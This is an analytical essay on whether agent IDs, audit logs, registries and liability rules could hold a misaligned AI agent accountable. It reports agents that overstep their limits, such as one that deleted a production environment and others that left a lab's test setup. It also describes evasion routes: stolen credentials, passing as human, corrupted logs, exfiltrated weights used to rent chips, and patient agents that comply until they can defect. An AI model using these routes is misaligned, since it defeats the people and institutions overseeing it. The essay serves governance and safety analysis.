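# Could a capable misaligned AI agent evade identity, logging and accountability systems?

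## What agent IDs and audit logs are, and which agents they face

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions, such as running code, sending messages or buying things. Agent IDs and audit logs are proposed ways to keep track of agents. An agent ID is a verifiable identifier that an agent presents to the people and services it deals with, and an audit log is a record of its actions kept for later inspection. With both, an investigator should be able to trace a payment, a message or a deleted file to the agent behind it, and then to the person or company responsible for that agent. The last step matters because an agent has no legal standing of its own. Standards bodies in the United States, China and the United Nations system all worked on the subject in 2026. It remains an open question whether these measures would work against a capable misaligned agent, meaning one that pursues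 something its developer and its user did not intend.

### Agents, instances and misalignment

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), by Chan, Wei and colleagues, which catalogues technical systems that could surround agents. It describes an agent as a machine-learning model plus whatever gives it basic function, such as memory and the software through which it calls on tools. The model alone is a very large set of numbers produced by training, and it does nothing until someone runs it. An agent instance is one running copy, set up for a particular user, with its own task, tools and history. Chan and colleagues compare instances to processes on a computer. A person can open the same program twice, and the operating system gives each run its own number. The distinction matters because a million people may use agents built on one model, and if a single instance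 starts emptying bank accounts, nobody wants to cut off all the others.

Copying makes identity harder to establish for agents than for people. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, a survey of roughly 80 sources, point out that anyone who holds a model's weights can run many instances of it at once, so nothing enforces the uniqueness of an instance unless its identity is tied to particular hardware. They also find that "identity" can refer to the trained model, the configured agent, the process now running on some machine, or the authority that a person has delegated. Proving one of these does not prove the others, and a certificate that a trusted process is running does not guarantee what the process will do next.

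Misalignment also differs from misuse, although the damage may look the same. A fraudster who has an agent phone pensioners is misusing it, and the agent is doing what he asked. No human directs the harm a misaligned agent causes. Prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that an agent reads and then obeys, is harder to classify. In October 2026 the US standards agency NIST and two US security agencies published guidance on incidents during training and evaluation. According to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a column by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, the guidance treats injected actions as instructed ones and so excludes them from its definition of a control incident. That exclusion is sensible, since an attacker did direct the harm.

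Chan and colleagues expect attribution to discourage misuse. A person who knows that others can trace an action back to him has a reason to hold back. When the agent is misaligned, the

 person identified may not have expected the action either. Tracing it still shows who has to stop the agent and who may have to pay, but it is much less clear that the prospect of being traced would restrain the agent itself. Chan and colleagues seem aware of this. They describe human oversight and the undoing of actions as the tools most useful against misuse or misalignment, and they credit IDs more loosely with helping agents to cooperate and people to address harms.

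### What the pieces are

Chan and colleagues class all of this as agent infrastructure, meaning systems and shared protocols outside the agent that shape how it interacts with the world. They compare it to traffic lights and speed cameras, which affect whoever is driving, whereas driver training changes the driver. They say agent infrastructure has three functions, attribution, interaction and response.

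Attribution means tying actions and other facts to particular agents, users or other parties. Its basic component is identity binding, in which somebody authenticates the legal identity of a person or company and then links it to an agent, an instance or an action. Number plates do this for cars. The link need not be public. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it only when there is cause, much as an internet provider can hand over a subscriber's details in a criminal investigation. Alternatively, the counterparty (whoever the agent is dealing with) might learn only that some real person is responsible. The bound party could be the user, an employer, or an insurer that has taken on part of the risk.

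Certification covers claims about an instance and the ways of making, checking and revoking them. A certificate might state which tools the agent can reach, how much autonomy its user has given it, or how it handles private data. These claims are only as reliable as the checks behind them. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study they cite found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one.

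An agent ID is, at a minimum, a unique identifier for an instance of an agent, with cryptography to stop another agent from passing it off as its own. It may also carry certificates and a bound identity. Existing tools are more limited. Internet addresses change, and several users can share one. A login token lets one service recognise one account, but it cannot connect an agent's actions at that service with its actions at another, or connect an agent with the sub-agents to which it delegated parts of a task. An agent ID could make those connections, provided that other parties recognise it and nobody has stolen it, two conditions that Chan and colleagues mention.

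Their catalogue does not list audit logs separately, though several of its items depend on them. For instance, checking what an agent can really do would probably involve reviewing a log of its behaviour. An ID identifies an agent but does not record what it has done. A log does, but unless it includes IDs, it may not show which of a thousand instances took an action.

The interaction function covers ways to shape an agent's interactions as they happen. Agent channels separate agent traffic from human traffic, so a service can shut off one without the other. Oversight layers detect actions that need review and let a person or a trusted automated system intervene. Chan and colleagues also list protocols for communication between agents and mechanisms that hold agents to their commitments. The response function covers what happens after something goes wrong, mainly incident reporting and rollbacks,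 which void or reverse an agent's actions.

### One purchase

Suppose a father asks an agent to buy a child's car seat for no more than £150. The agent's provider starts an instance and gives it an ID. The father has already proved his identity to the provider or his bank, and identity binding links that proof to the instance. He is its principal, the person on whose behalf it acts. The agent receives a credential, a signed token proving a right of access. The credential should allow only one purchase of up to £150 and expire that evening.

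The agent presents its ID at the shop's website. The shop can check that the identifier is genuine and backed by a legal person, and perhaps that a certificate describes the agent as one that asks its user before spending. Companies have begun to supply separate records for the payment. *‘Age of agentics’ prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability*, an article in the digital identity trade publication Biometric Update, describes several tools. A protocol called x402 lets machines pay. AP2 and Verifiable Intent capture the instructions and approvals behind a purchase, and x401 lets a shop request proof of who authorised it. The Legal Context Protocol, which the American Arbitration Association introduced with industry partners, covers the terms of the sale and the parties' recourse. These are the makers' own descriptions, and they don't show how many shops use the tools.

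The purchase leaves at least three logs: the provider's log of the instance's steps, the shop's log of the order, and the payment company's log of the transfer. The agent doesn't write the last two, so they are more useful if its own account is in doubt. If the agent instead orders six seats, the shop's log ties the order to the ID, the ID leads to the father, and the credential shows that he allowed £150. The shop can then report the incident and reverse the sale, the provider can suspend that one instance, and the two companies can dispute who pays the postage.

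Most agents do not yet work like this. In NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post on the identity practices of early agent deployments, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo write that people commonly hand their own passwords to their agents. If the father did this, the shop's log would show him buying six car seats, and the shop might be unable to tell that an agent was involved. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures in which only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent identities and 45.6% run them on shared access keys.

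### Four agents

How much agent IDs and audit logs would affect a misaligned agent depends on where it runs, who keeps the records and how well it can appear harmless. Most situations fall into four cases.

The easiest case for defenders is an agent that oversteps inside its own developer's systems, during training, testing or internal work. The developer issued its credentials, keeps the logs and can switch it off. The TechRadar column counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions in training or evaluation that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026, and puts the true number at more than 80. But about half of the disclosed incidents reached an outside party, including the July intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face.

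A deployed agent that exceeds its authority works for a customer under a valid ID. Fisher and Galluzzo warn that agents with broad instructions may try many routes to a goal and can do serious damage on the way, such as deleting whole datasets. They also warn that even an agent with strictly limited permissions may find ways to expand them. Such an agent doesn't need to hide its identity, because the harm comes entirely from how it uses its access.

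The self-sovereign agent pays for its own computing and has no human owner able to switch it off. Identity binding requires a legal person to link the agent to, and here there may be none. The original developer may have no control either. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) observe in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, an assessment by an international group of experts, that anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose parameters are freely available, and modify and run it beyond the original developer's control. They put such models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. Chan and colleagues concede that, even where humans are in charge, certifying the companies that build and host agents could achieve little if large numbers of users modify and deploy their own.

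The last kind of agent is strategically patient and more capable than the people overseeing it. It carries a valid ID, stays within its permissions and leaves clean logs for as long as that serves it, and misbehaves only when it expects to succeed. Until then its records are the same as a well-behaved agent's, so an overseer can learn very little from a long history of good conduct. Bengio and colleagues report that when developers train today's models on feedback about their written reasoning, the models may learn to leave out the suspicious steps and still produce the unwanted result. This falls far short of carrying out a plan over months, but it shows how an agent's record can improve without its behaviour improving.

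An agent can also move from one case to another. An agent that overreaches inside a laboratory and gets a copy of itself out would become self-sovereign, and a patient agent could begin as any of the other kinds.

### What exists in late 2026

NIST published ten design tenets for agent identity systems on 27 October 2026, drawing on more than 600 responses to its February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises the tenets. Each agent should have its own accountable identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and its actions should be recorded in a tamper-evident log, one in which changes can be detected. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not yet fully meet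 all ten tenets. In *Shaping the future of AI security*, the law firm Hogan Lovells notes that the project does not set out to identify or manage external agents from untrusted sources, although later versions may. The project therefore applies mainly to agents that an organisation has chosen to run, and for now it does not cover self-sovereign agents.

China's framework goes further, but it is only guidance at present. It is a series of seven documents, numbered GB/Z 185-2026, that gives every agent a unique identity code. According to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026), a registration provider verifies the agent, opens an account, issues the code and credentials, and can later suspend or revoke them. Two agents must authenticate each other before they interact. SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization*, a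 briefing for European companies, reports that the Chinese standards authority intends to make the identity-code standards mandatory after pilots. Lin and Zhang (2026) report in *China unveils first national standard system for AI agent interconnection* that more than 2,000 codes were issued at a July conference in Beijing, a tiny number compared with any plausible count of agents.

The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for digital technologies, is at an earlier stage. On 9 July, ITU (2026) announced a focus group on trust and identity for humans and AI agents. Its first meeting is due in Paris in November and its second in Geneva in January 2027. The group plans to produce common definitions, reference designs and a roadmap for standards, none of which would compel anyone to comply. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* points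 out that a standard can specify what evidence an agent must leave behind, but governments have to decide who must comply, who inspects and what the consequences of failure are.

Bengio and colleagues judged in November 2025 that it was "too early to assess" how effective such systems are or how practical they would be at scale, and they listed resistance to tampering and circumvention among the problems still to solve. In the year since, standards bodies have mostly added specifications, and NIST's practical demonstrations have not yet taken place.

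## The objection that IDs and logs bind only agents that comply

The simplest objection to agent IDs and audit logs is that a misaligned agent would not go along with them. A burglar does not sign the visitors' book. Put so loosely, the objection would count equally against number plates and passports, which do some good even though criminals ignore them. A stronger version has to explain why a capable misaligned agent would escape where an ordinary criminal often fails:

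1. An ID or a log can restrain an agent only through actions that somebody links to the ID or records in the log.
2. Nobody makes every agent identify itself for every consequential action, so an agent can do serious harm outside the system if it is able and inclined to.
3. A misaligned agent that expects people to stop it, once they know what it is doing, has a reason to stay outside.
4. An agent capable enough to cause severe harm is probably capable enough to stay outside, at least for the actions that matter.
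5. The threat of a penalty will not bring it back in, because it has nothing that a court or regulator can take.

IDs and logs therefore mainly restrain agents that would have behaved acceptably anyway or whose owners would have corrected them. They do little about capable misaligned agents.

Someone could accept this objection and still want agent IDs for handling refunds, fraud and ordinary mistakes. But defenders of IDs and logs dispute two of its premises. The first is that agents can act without identifying themselves. This is true in 2026, but rules could change it by requiring counterparties to refuse unidentified agents and by making operators liable for them. The second is that an agent able to do severe harm would also be able to hide. This is closer to a guess, and defenders reply that the first misaligned agents will be too weak to evade much for long.

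Many harmful agents also have no motive to evade IDs and logs. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., 2026), a study of how outsiders might detect AI systems operating beyond human control, describes a December 2025 incident at Amazon's cloud business. A coding agent assigned to fix a routine bug decided that the most efficient solution was to delete and rebuild the production environment, which caused a 13-hour outage. By this account, the agent was taking a shortcut and had no reason to hide. IDs and logs work normally on such an agent, and would at least show who had given it access to the production environment.

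### How an agent could fall outside the system

An agent could carry no ID and deal only with parties that do not ask for one. It could act under someone else's ID or credential, so that the log identifies the wrong person. It could avoid the rules for agents by passing for a human, or run on hardware that nobody checks. It could also corrupt the log so that the entries no longer match what happened.

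A missing ID at least alerts an investigator to the gap. A stolen ID is worse because it points to an innocent party and may end the inquiry early. Detection also depends on where the agent runs. Bollinger and colleagues, who interviewed 14 practitioners, conclude that outsiders can detect less when agents run on a mix of cloud and local machines than when they run entirely in the cloud, and less still when everything runs locally.

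### Why coverage can mislead

The share of agents that carry an ID, the obvious measure of an ID system, can be much higher than the share of harm those agents cause. Suppose 1,000 agents operate in a market and 990 have valid IDs, but the other 10 cause 80% of the harm. IDs then cover 99% of agents but only 20% of harm. Even if IDs prevented half the harm done by the agents that carry them, which would be a very good result, total harm would fall by only a tenth. Registering five more agents might not help much either. If those five had caused 1% of the harm between them, the share of agents covered would rise to 99.5% and the share of harm covered to 21%.

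The share of harm that IDs cover depends on how much more harmful the agents without IDs are. Let *c* be the share of agents with IDs, and let *r* be the average harm from an agent without an ID divided by the average harm from an agent with one. IDs then cover *c* / (*c* + (1 − *c*) × *r*) of the harm. With *c* at 99%, that is 91% if *r* is 10 and about half if *r* is 100. In the example, *r* is 396. So the objection holds only if agents without IDs are, on average, far more harmful than agents with them.

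There are reasons to expect a high ratio. Agents with something to hide have the most to gain from operating without IDs, so they will be overrepresented among the agents that lack them. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, argue that even a few agents that can fund themselves, copy themselves and resist shutdown could have a disproportionate effect. They cite the precedents of early malware and botnets, which looked marginal at first.

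But nobody has measured the ratio, and the 80% in the example is an assumption. The known incidents mostly involve agents with a known owner, like the one at Amazon. Bollinger and colleagues also give near-term priority to agents that an institution has legitimately deployed but that exceed their intended limits, because this requires no capability that AI systems lack today. This evidence probably makes the ratio look lower than it is. An incident is usually recorded as the work of an AI agent because somebody traced it to one, so harm from untraced agents is missing from the count.

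The number of IDs can also be a poor guide to the number of independent agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis the Australian government commissioned from the Gradient Institute, gives the example of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Moltbook had more than 1.5 million agents, but security researchers could establish only about 17,000 human principals behind them, or roughly 88 agents each. Reid and colleagues treat this as some evidence of fabricated identities, although a person may openly run dozens of agents. In either case, a shop that receives 50 good reviews from 50 agents may be seeing only one person's opinion.

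### Deterring, incapacitating and informing

Whether an agent's refusal to comply matters depends on what accountability is meant to achieve. Accountability can deter an agent by making it expect a penalty, incapacitate it by taking away its access, money or computing power, and inform people about what happened so that they can repair the damage and prevent a repeat. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), which treats legal personhood as a practical way of assigning duties, similarly lists deterrence, the removal of a faulty AI and reform through corrective feedback. It adds that punishment can satisfy people's wish for justice.

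The objection is strongest against deterrence. An agent that weighs consequences will hold back from an act if *p* × *L* is greater than *G*, where *p* is the chance that a penalty reaches the agent, *L* is how much the penalty would set back its goals, and *G* is what it gains from the act. IDs and logs can raise *p* but do not affect *L*. *How to Count AIs* (2026), an article on liability for AI agents, similarly says that competent agents will refrain from harm if the law's response impedes their goals on balance, but that a penalty falling on some other AI will not deter the one responsible.

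For many agents, *L* may be close to zero. According to *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026), most deployed systems have no lasting preferences about their own future. A model often keeps no information from one call to the next unless developers build a way to preserve it. A fine or a bad reputation would not deter such a system. A more persistent agent might care about consequences but have no property to lose, which is why some legal scholars propose giving AIs property rights.

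If the agent has an owner, deterrence can work through the owner, who has money and a reputation to lose. The prospect of paying for damage gives the owner a reason to supervise the agent or choose a safer one. Qu and colleagues point out that this assumes an identifiable owner who stays accountable, and a self-sovereign agent may keep running after the person who launched it has lost interest or control. Some owners may not mind the risk. Hyperdimensional's *on the loose*, an essay on self-sovereign AI, reports that its writer has met people, some of them well-resourced, who intend to release swarms of such agents.

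The same essay offers a good reply based on deterrence. A self-sovereign agent pays for its own computing, so it must have some money, and it needs continued access to services to pursue its goals. If each such agent had a persistent ID, criminal agents could face blacklisting and asset freezes, while lawful ones could keep trading. This would give even an agent with no owner a reason to obey the law.

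I think the premise that a misaligned agent has nothing to lose is therefore too strong.

An agent with no owner and no assets would struggle to keep running unless it used someone else's computers. The important question is whether anyone can reach the assets it has. The essay also considers blacklisting every self-sovereign instance of a model when one commits a crime, though it concedes that the real threshold would have to be much higher. Blacklisting would deter an agent only if it cared what happened to the other instances.

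Making agents care more about penalties could encourage the evasion that the penalties are meant to prevent. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* warns that an agent with a strong interest in its own survival might resist shutdown or conceal its defects. Using the agent's money to compensate victims is safer. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* suggests requiring agents to have registered capital or insurance, on the model of the Roman *peculium*, a fund that an owner granted to a slave for doing business. Such a fund could pay a victim even if the threat of losing it did not influence the agent.

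Incapacitation does not require the agent to care about anything. In *38.1*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, Filan (2024) asked Alan Chan, lead author on the infrastructure catalogue, to compare different kinds of traffic safety measure. Chan said the equivalent of brighter road markings helps agents that are in some sense law-abiding or respond to incentives. He thought identification works "even if your agents are bad", because other agents can refuse to deal with them.

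Refusing to deal with an agent works only if the refusal applies to the right agent and continues to apply to it. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* compares an agent that returns under fresh credentials to a phoenix company, which closes to escape its debts and reopens under another name. Reid and colleagues add that, without a central provider, there is no reliable way to tell everyone that a credential is no longer valid. Qu and colleagues describe how an agent that copies itself persists if it brings new working copies online faster than others take them down. IDs would help defenders find only the copies that carried them. The objection therefore still has some force here, though it is now about whether defenders can keep up with the agent.

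Information is the hardest of the three for an agent to block by refusing to comply, because other people record much of it. If the agent that bought six car seats had carried no ID, the shop would still have had the order, the payment and a delivery address. Chan and colleagues suggest that reports from counterparties could partly make up for the lack of monitoring when people run agents on their own machines. But they doubt that a counterparty would know enough about an anonymous agent to help an investigation much further. A company can still use a log without IDs to find out which files an agent deleted and which security hole to close, but not who should pay for the damage.

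### Who accepts the objection, and for which agents

Several supporters of agent IDs accept part of the objection. Reid and colleagues write that "identity-based controls reach only the population they cover". Commercial platforms can issue IDs to their own agents, but agents that people host themselves have no comparable issuer, and nobody in a voluntary scheme can compel them to join. This concession applies to the open internet, where Reid and colleagues still recommend voluntary standards because participants can at least verify one another. They think good design can guarantee a shared identity system where one organisation runs all the agents, or where several organisations have agreed on common rules.

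Chan and colleagues concede that separate channels for agent traffic become less effective if few agents use them, and that monitoring those channels may miss incidents elsewhere. By contrast, oversight layers and rollbacks help with a malfunctioning agent even if few organisations adopt them. In *You Should Work on Agent Infrastructure*, a talk to alignment researchers, Chan calls enforcing IDs "an important open question".

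Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) warn that an AI with no human principal might run on poorly monitored infrastructure to avoid detection, and that people harmed by untraceable agents have no recourse. They propose a registry that links each agent to a legal person under a pseudonym. They want stricter requirements for consequential activities, such as opening a bank account or renting AI chips, but the basic design lets counterparties skip verification or ignore identity entirely. This keeps down the cost of ordinary transactions, but the objection still holds wherever a counterparty doesn't ask for identification.

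Qu and colleagues come closest to stating the whole objection. They argue that regulation may reduce compliant deployments without eliminating anonymous or non-compliant ones, and that central control by cloud providers or governments affects how common self-sovereign agents are but cannot rule them out. They therefore favour prevention, such as watching for unusual purchases of computing, over relying on penalties after the fact. In April 2026 they acknowledged that no fully self-sovereign agent yet existed.

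Qu and colleagues and Hadfield and colleagues both have agents without an owner in mind, though Hadfield's group also worries about people who deploy agents anonymously. The argument does not automatically carry over to an agent inside its developer's systems or one working for a customer, because such an agent still depends on credentials and computing that somebody else controls. Hyperdimensional makes this distinction about the agents that left OpenAI's test environment in July 2026. They had gone rogue, but their weights stayed on OpenAI's hardware, so a person could in principle have shut them down. To get fully outside its developer's control, an agent like that would first have to escape from the developer's own systems, where the developer has the best chance of noticing.

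The objection applies least to a strategically patient agent, because such an agent complies while it waits. It would be among the 990 agents with valid IDs, so once it misbehaved, an investigator could easily find out whose it was.

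## The reply that the duty falls on everyone the agent deals with

The main reply from defenders of agent IDs is that shops, banks, websites and cloud companies can refuse to serve an agent without an ID, so the system does not rely on a misaligned agent volunteering for one. Laws on selling alcohol similarly require the shopkeeper to check a customer's age, whether or not the customer agrees with the law.

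### The environment as a lever

Alan Chan makes this argument in a talk to alignment researchers. He expects companies to deploy some misaligned agents, either because training does not carry over to situations the developer never foresaw or because competition pushes companies to release agents too early. He therefore wants a backup for when alignment fails. Unlike a chatbot, an agent acts directly on its surroundings. To defraud someone, it must reach the victim, hold a conversation and get the money out of an account, and other people run the services it needs for each step. If all of them refuse to deal with it, the agent has no effect on the world, whatever it is trying to do.

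The argument doesn't depend on total refusal. Chan and colleagues claim only that restricting an agent's interactions restricts the harm it can do. The checks can also be limited to certain services. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), an earlier paper with Chan as lead author, recommends targeting those with a direct impact on the world, such as services that move large sums or contact people.

In one of its examples, a user tells an agent to make scam calls. The agent creates sub-agents, perhaps through several companies, and each one phones different victims. If the telephone company requires an ID from each sub-agent before connecting its calls, the call records will link the sub-agents to the agent that created them. According to the paper, police could probably trace the calls through internet providers anyway, so the IDs might only save time.

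The argument covers only harm that requires somebody's cooperation. *How to Count AIs* points out that a pedestrian struck by an AI-operated vehicle never had a chance to refuse it. An agent that breaks into a company's network does not ask the company for service either. It still needs a computer to run on and an internet connection, and the suppliers of these could refuse it, but only if they know what they are serving.

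### Refusing agents by default

Under a default-deny rule, a service turns away any agent that does not present valid identification. The usual alternative is a blacklist, which an agent can escape by returning under a new name. With default-deny, a new name is useless until someone the service trusts has vouched for it.

Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites, runs a partial version of this. *The age of agents*, a company post by Lee from August 2025, describes how Cloudflare recognises agents. The company that runs an agent's browser attaches a cryptographic signature to each request. Cloudflare checks the signature, and the website's owner can set rules for the agents Cloudflare has recognised. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid signature, so a stranger cannot simply claim to be ChatGPT. The first agents in the scheme were ChatGPT agent, Goose, Browserbase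 and Anchor Browser.

Cloudflare has since become stricter. According to Lee and Becker's July 2026 post, *Your site, your rules*, the company now blocks unverified bots by default and admits verified ones only if the website's settings allow that type of bot. For websites that joined on or after 15 September, the default settings keep even verified agents off pages with advertisements. A bot that abuses its access can lose its verified status across the more than 20% of web domains that use Cloudflare.

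The filter doesn't depend on the agent's goodwill, because the filter makes the decision and the agent cannot forge the signature. But the signature may identify only the platform. If a thousand customers use the same remote browser, the signature shows a website which company supplied the browser but not which customer sent the agent. Lee and Becker propose that each request carry the operator's name through every intermediary that handles it.

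A harder problem is that Cloudflare's rule applies only to visitors that its filter recognises as bots, so an agent that passes for a human is treated as one. Chan and colleagues note that CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to tell people from machines, tend to be unreliable, and that other behavioural tests work only while agents behave differently from people. A service can avoid the problem by demanding identification from everyone, as banks do. Default-deny therefore depends at least partly on the agent's cooperation unless it also applies to people, or people have no reason to visit.

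A service can reduce the problem by creating an agent channel, which is a separate interface for agents or a block of internet addresses reserved for their traffic. The service requires an ID on this channel and offers something in return, such as faster responses or permission to make more requests. It also limits how much any visitor can do through the interface meant for people. Honest agents then have a good reason to use the agent channel, and a dishonest agent that tries the human interface might be able to send only a few dozen messages a day instead of thousands.

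Chan and colleagues warned in 2025 that the opportunity might be brief. Agents struggled with websites designed for people, which made a simpler interface attractive, but it becomes less attractive as agents improve.

Legislation could make agent channels compulsory. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, describes a draft US law that Senator Mark Warner released in June. It would require platforms with at least 50 million US customers to maintain an interface for agents that users have authorised. The law is meant to promote competition, for example by letting an Amazon customer shop with an agent other than Amazon's. It would limit platforms' freedom to refuse agents. But the authorisation must come from a user, who can revoke it, so a platform could presumably still turn away an agent that no user has authorised.

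### A registry of pseudonyms

Counterparties can demand IDs only if somebody issues them and records the names behind them. On 8 and 9 August 2026, 25 people from universities, AI companies, industry, and standards and regulatory bodies discussed this at a workshop that Gillian Hadfield and the Center for AI Safety hosted. Hadfield and colleagues published the resulting design.

An agent registers with a third party, which ties it to its principal and gives it a "pairwise pseudonymous identifier". Hadfield and colleagues compare the identifier to a licence plate, which means little to a passer-by. In identity standards, "pairwise" normally means that each counterparty sees a different identifier, so two shops cannot combine their records of one customer. If the registry worked this way, it would protect privacy, but a shop that had trouble with an agent could not warn other shops by publishing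 its identifier, so the registry would have to act on the shop's complaint.

The registry also holds an agent profile, which would list the models the agent uses, the tests they have been through and the company that provides the agent. It would also record the principal, what the agent may do and who gave it permission. Other entries would depend on the setting and could include a short description of the agent's goal.

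Each counterparty decides how much to check. A shop selling a £150 car seat might confirm only that the agent has an identifier, or check nothing at all. A bank asked to move a large sum could query the profile for proof of authorisation and ask who the principal is. Hadfield and colleagues suggest that a neutral third party could hold the sensitive data and release it only through legal process, after an agent has caused harm. If the father's agent ordered six car seats and he refused to pay, the shop would not learn his name from the identifier, but a court could order the third party to release it.

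Hadfield and colleagues also want the system to track an agent's ancestry and permissions as it splits, copies itself or merges with others, and to work for agents that exist for 20 milliseconds or 20 years. They do not explain how a registry would meet these demanding requirements.

They say the scheme could begin without a new law or government body if companies adopted existing and proposed standards. That would make it easier to launch, but nobody would have to register an agent or check one. A registry that verified principals as casually as TRUSTe verified privacy policies would be worse than no registry, because counterparties would trust it.

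### An unregistered agent tries to rent chips

Hadfield and colleagues would require more than a bare ID for some activities, including renting AI chips. Suppose a misaligned agent on its developer's computers has copied its weights to storage elsewhere and now tries to rent chips to run the copy. *How to Count AIs* compares such a copy to DNA in a test tube, because the copy can do nothing until somebody runs it.

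The agent tries to buy from a cloud company that identifies every customer. It has no identifier to show, so the company refuses the sale. The company does not need to work out that the agent is dangerous, or even that it is an agent.

If the agent applies to a registry, the registry will issue an identifier only if a legal person agrees to serve as the agent's principal. The registry can then give that person's name to a court.

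A misaligned agent might present another agent's ID. This could pass a check of the ID alone, but a cloud company that queries the ID's profile would also see whether that agent's principal had authorised it to rent computing power. An ID for an agent that buys car seats would fail. An ID for an agent that manages a company's computing might pass, at least until that company saw the charge on its bill.

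A person could also rent the chips and let the agent use them. *IDs for AI Systems* compares this to buying alcohol for minors and doubts that anyone could reliably prevent it. The renter's name would still be on the account, which gives investigators a lead and the renter a reason to hesitate.

The agent's remaining option is a cloud company that doesn't check its identity. *How to Count AIs* predicts that market pressure will help somewhat, because sellers prefer customers they can sue. But some sellers want anonymity, and others would rather not check, because it costs money and drives away business. The article therefore proposes a legal duty to verify, under which a business that skipped the check could become jointly liable with the agent's side for the damage. A cloud company that rented chips to an unregistered agent would then risk paying for any damage the agent did with them.

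*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes a similar duty for AI models. Commercial buyers would face penalties for using a model without checking its registration, as employers do if they don't check that a new employee may work in the country. This would spread enforcement across thousands of businesses. It would also give the government an off-switch, because buyers would have to stop using a model once the government suspended its registration. Hadfield notes that the off-switch might require checking the registration each time a customer's software calls the model. For agents, the equivalent would be for a cloud company to check the ID throughout the rental as well as at the start.

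### Making people answer for their agents

Liability can work through the people and companies that deal with an agent, even if the agent itself is indifferent to penalties. A cloud company can refuse to serve it, a developer can test and contain it, and a user can limit its access.

IDs help by making it more likely that a claim reaches the right party. Suppose a company's agent has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing £10 million of damage, and a monitoring system that costs £3,000 a year would halve that chance. The system prevents £5,000 of expected damage a year. If victims can always trace the agent to the company, buying the system saves the company money. If they can trace it only half the time, the company saves just £2,500 in expected claims, which is less than the system costs. Better attribution makes the agent safer here by giving the company a financial reason to monitor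 it, even though the threat of a lawsuit has no effect on the agent itself.

Courts already have some law to apply. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a law firm's overview, finds no US federal statute on liability for AI agents, but says the leading restatement of American agency law treats a program as an instrument of the person using it. In 2024 a tribunal held Air Canada liable for a wrong answer from its chatbot, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for itself. Laws against hacking fit less well because they generally require intentional or knowing conduct, and a company may have had no idea that its agent was breaking into anything. A victim would probably have to argue that the company was negligent.

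A Senate bill announced on 1 October 2026 would expose both the builders of agents and the businesses that run them to civil and criminal liability for hacking by agents. Dickinson Wright reports that one large AI provider's contracts make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such terms put the cost on customers, who can restrict the agent's access but cannot retrain the model.

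Liability is also a weaker deterrent for the largest harms. A start-up worth £1 million cannot pay more than £1 million, so a small chance of a £1 billion disaster costs it no more than the same chance of a £1 million one. And once an agent has escaped, its former owner may owe damages without being able to stop it. Liability therefore has to reduce the risk earlier, by giving the developer a reason to prevent the escape.

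Some proposals add a reward for registering. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a scheme by the legal scholar Kevin Werbach in which basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier. A higher tier records the agent's function, access to data, degree of autonomy and the party responsible for deploying it, and gives that party legal protections. This could persuade many ordinary businesses to register. But if the protections reduce what an owner pays when an agent causes harm, they also weaken the owner's reason to supervise it.

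### Rewarding agents that obey the law

A self-sovereign agent has no owner for a court to pursue. Dean Ball, who wrote the Hyperdimensional essay on such agents, makes a separate case for giving them IDs. He thinks their arrival is inevitable and wants lawful conduct to pay. Some will freelance to pay for their computing, and Ball expects competition among them to push their pay down to subsistence, while crime can pay much better.

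He argues that a total ban would push these agents further into crime by shutting them out of lawful work, and compares the ban to the War on Drugs. Blacklisting would also have no effect under a ban, because the agents would have no lawful work to lose.

Ball's persistent IDs, which he compares to Social Security numbers, would instead let agents without a responsible human do lawful work. He would still bar them from some activities, such as buying houses and operating bulldozers.

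This conflicts with the workshop design, in which every agent needs a legal person behind it. Hadfield and colleagues' registry could not register a self-sovereign agent, while Ball would register it and let it work. Like Ball, *How to Count AIs* argues that going rogue becomes less attractive as lawful activity becomes more rewarding. But it proposes that agents act through companies that humans own and AIs run, so there would still be a human to hold responsible.

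The incentive Ball describes depends on people connecting an agent's crimes to its ID. Otherwise, an agent could earn a lawful income under its ID, commit crimes without one, and keep the income from both. The ID would make its lawful business easier without deterring its crimes. To be deterred, the agent has to expect that anonymous crime will be difficult or that investigators will trace it, so Ball's argument needs the same enforcement as the others.

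A patient misaligned agent could also obey the law while it accumulates wealth. *How to Count AIs* replies that courts can monitor and confiscate wealth that an agent acquires openly, whereas an agent without lawful options would gather resources in less visible ways. This is a reasonable argument for preferring visible wealth, as long as the agent has not become too powerful for a court to confiscate its wealth.

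### How much enforcement the reply needs

Chan called enforcement an open question and suggested repurposing anti-bot software to demand IDs. But an agent looking for chips needs only one supplier. Suppose 20 companies rent suitable chips, and each has a 95% chance of stopping an unregistered agent. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least one fails to stop it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Even if each company has a 99% chance of stopping it, the chance is about 18%.

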